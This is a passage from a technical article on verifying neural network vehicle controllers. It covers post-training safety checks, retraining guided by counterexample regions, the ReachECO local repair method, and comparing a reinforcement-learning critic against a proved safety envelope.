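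Mitsch responds by running the compliance check after training. If the check succeeds, it proves the network safe, however it was trained. If it fails, it returns counterexample regions in which a monitor can protect the system. Shaping then only has to make the check more likely to succeed and the monitor's interventions rarer. The check is necessary even when simulations look perfect. The second highway network looked perfect in simulation but failed the check.

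Counterexample regions can also guide further training. Teuber and colleagues retrained their larger cruise control network, which was unsafe on about 3% of its inputs. They started about 13% of the runs inside the counterexample regions because this share worked best. After two rounds of retraining, N³V proved the network safe except at gaps below 0.08 and closing speeds of at most 2.

An emergency braking controller can cover the small remaining region, where full braking lies in the envelope. The network drives everywhere else, and the proof guarantees that its commands lie in the envelope there. The system therefore stays in the invariant even if it repeatedly enters and leaves the region. The combination only needs to test whether the state lies in that region.

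Retraining may introduce new faults because it can change the network's commands everywhere, so each round needs a new check. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* instead proposes a local repair method called ReachECO. It works on controllers that divide the states into cells and assign one action to each cell. When a closed-loop analysis finds a possible violation, ReachECO looks for other actions that lead to a safe continuation. If it finds none, it goes back one step and tries again, since the decisive mistake may have happened earlier. It then changes only the affected cells. The method repaired unsafe controllers for cruise control, docking and a car.

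A proved envelope would make much of this backward search unnecessary. Its invariant already excludes the states from which it cannot guarantee safety, so the point to intervene is the first command the envelope rejects.

### When a critic and an envelope disagree

Some reinforcement learning methods train an actor network, which chooses actions, together with a critic network, which predicts how good their results will be. Mitsch suggests comparing the critic's predictions with the envelope's input conditions. If the critic rates an action highly but the envelope forbids it, either the critic overestimates the action or the envelope is too strict.

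Suppose a critic gives a high value to coasting from 150 m at a closing speed of 30 m/s, which an envelope that assumes braking of 3 m/s² forbids. The envelope is too strict if the brakes reliably deliver 5 m/s², but if they may deliver only 3 m/s², the critic overestimates the value of coasting, perhaps because it was trained on data from cars with good brakes.

A critic usually estimates the average result under the conditions it was trained in, while an envelope covers the worst case. A critic may therefore predict typical journeys correctly and still be a poor guide to safety.

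Mitsch reports that Kopylov and colleagues made an informal comparison of this kind, but he lists a formal method for finding the cause as an open challenge. An optimality proof, such as those for several of CESAR's envelopes, would narrow the search by showing that the envelope permits every command that is safe in the model. If that envelope is still too strict, the model's assumptions must be too strict.
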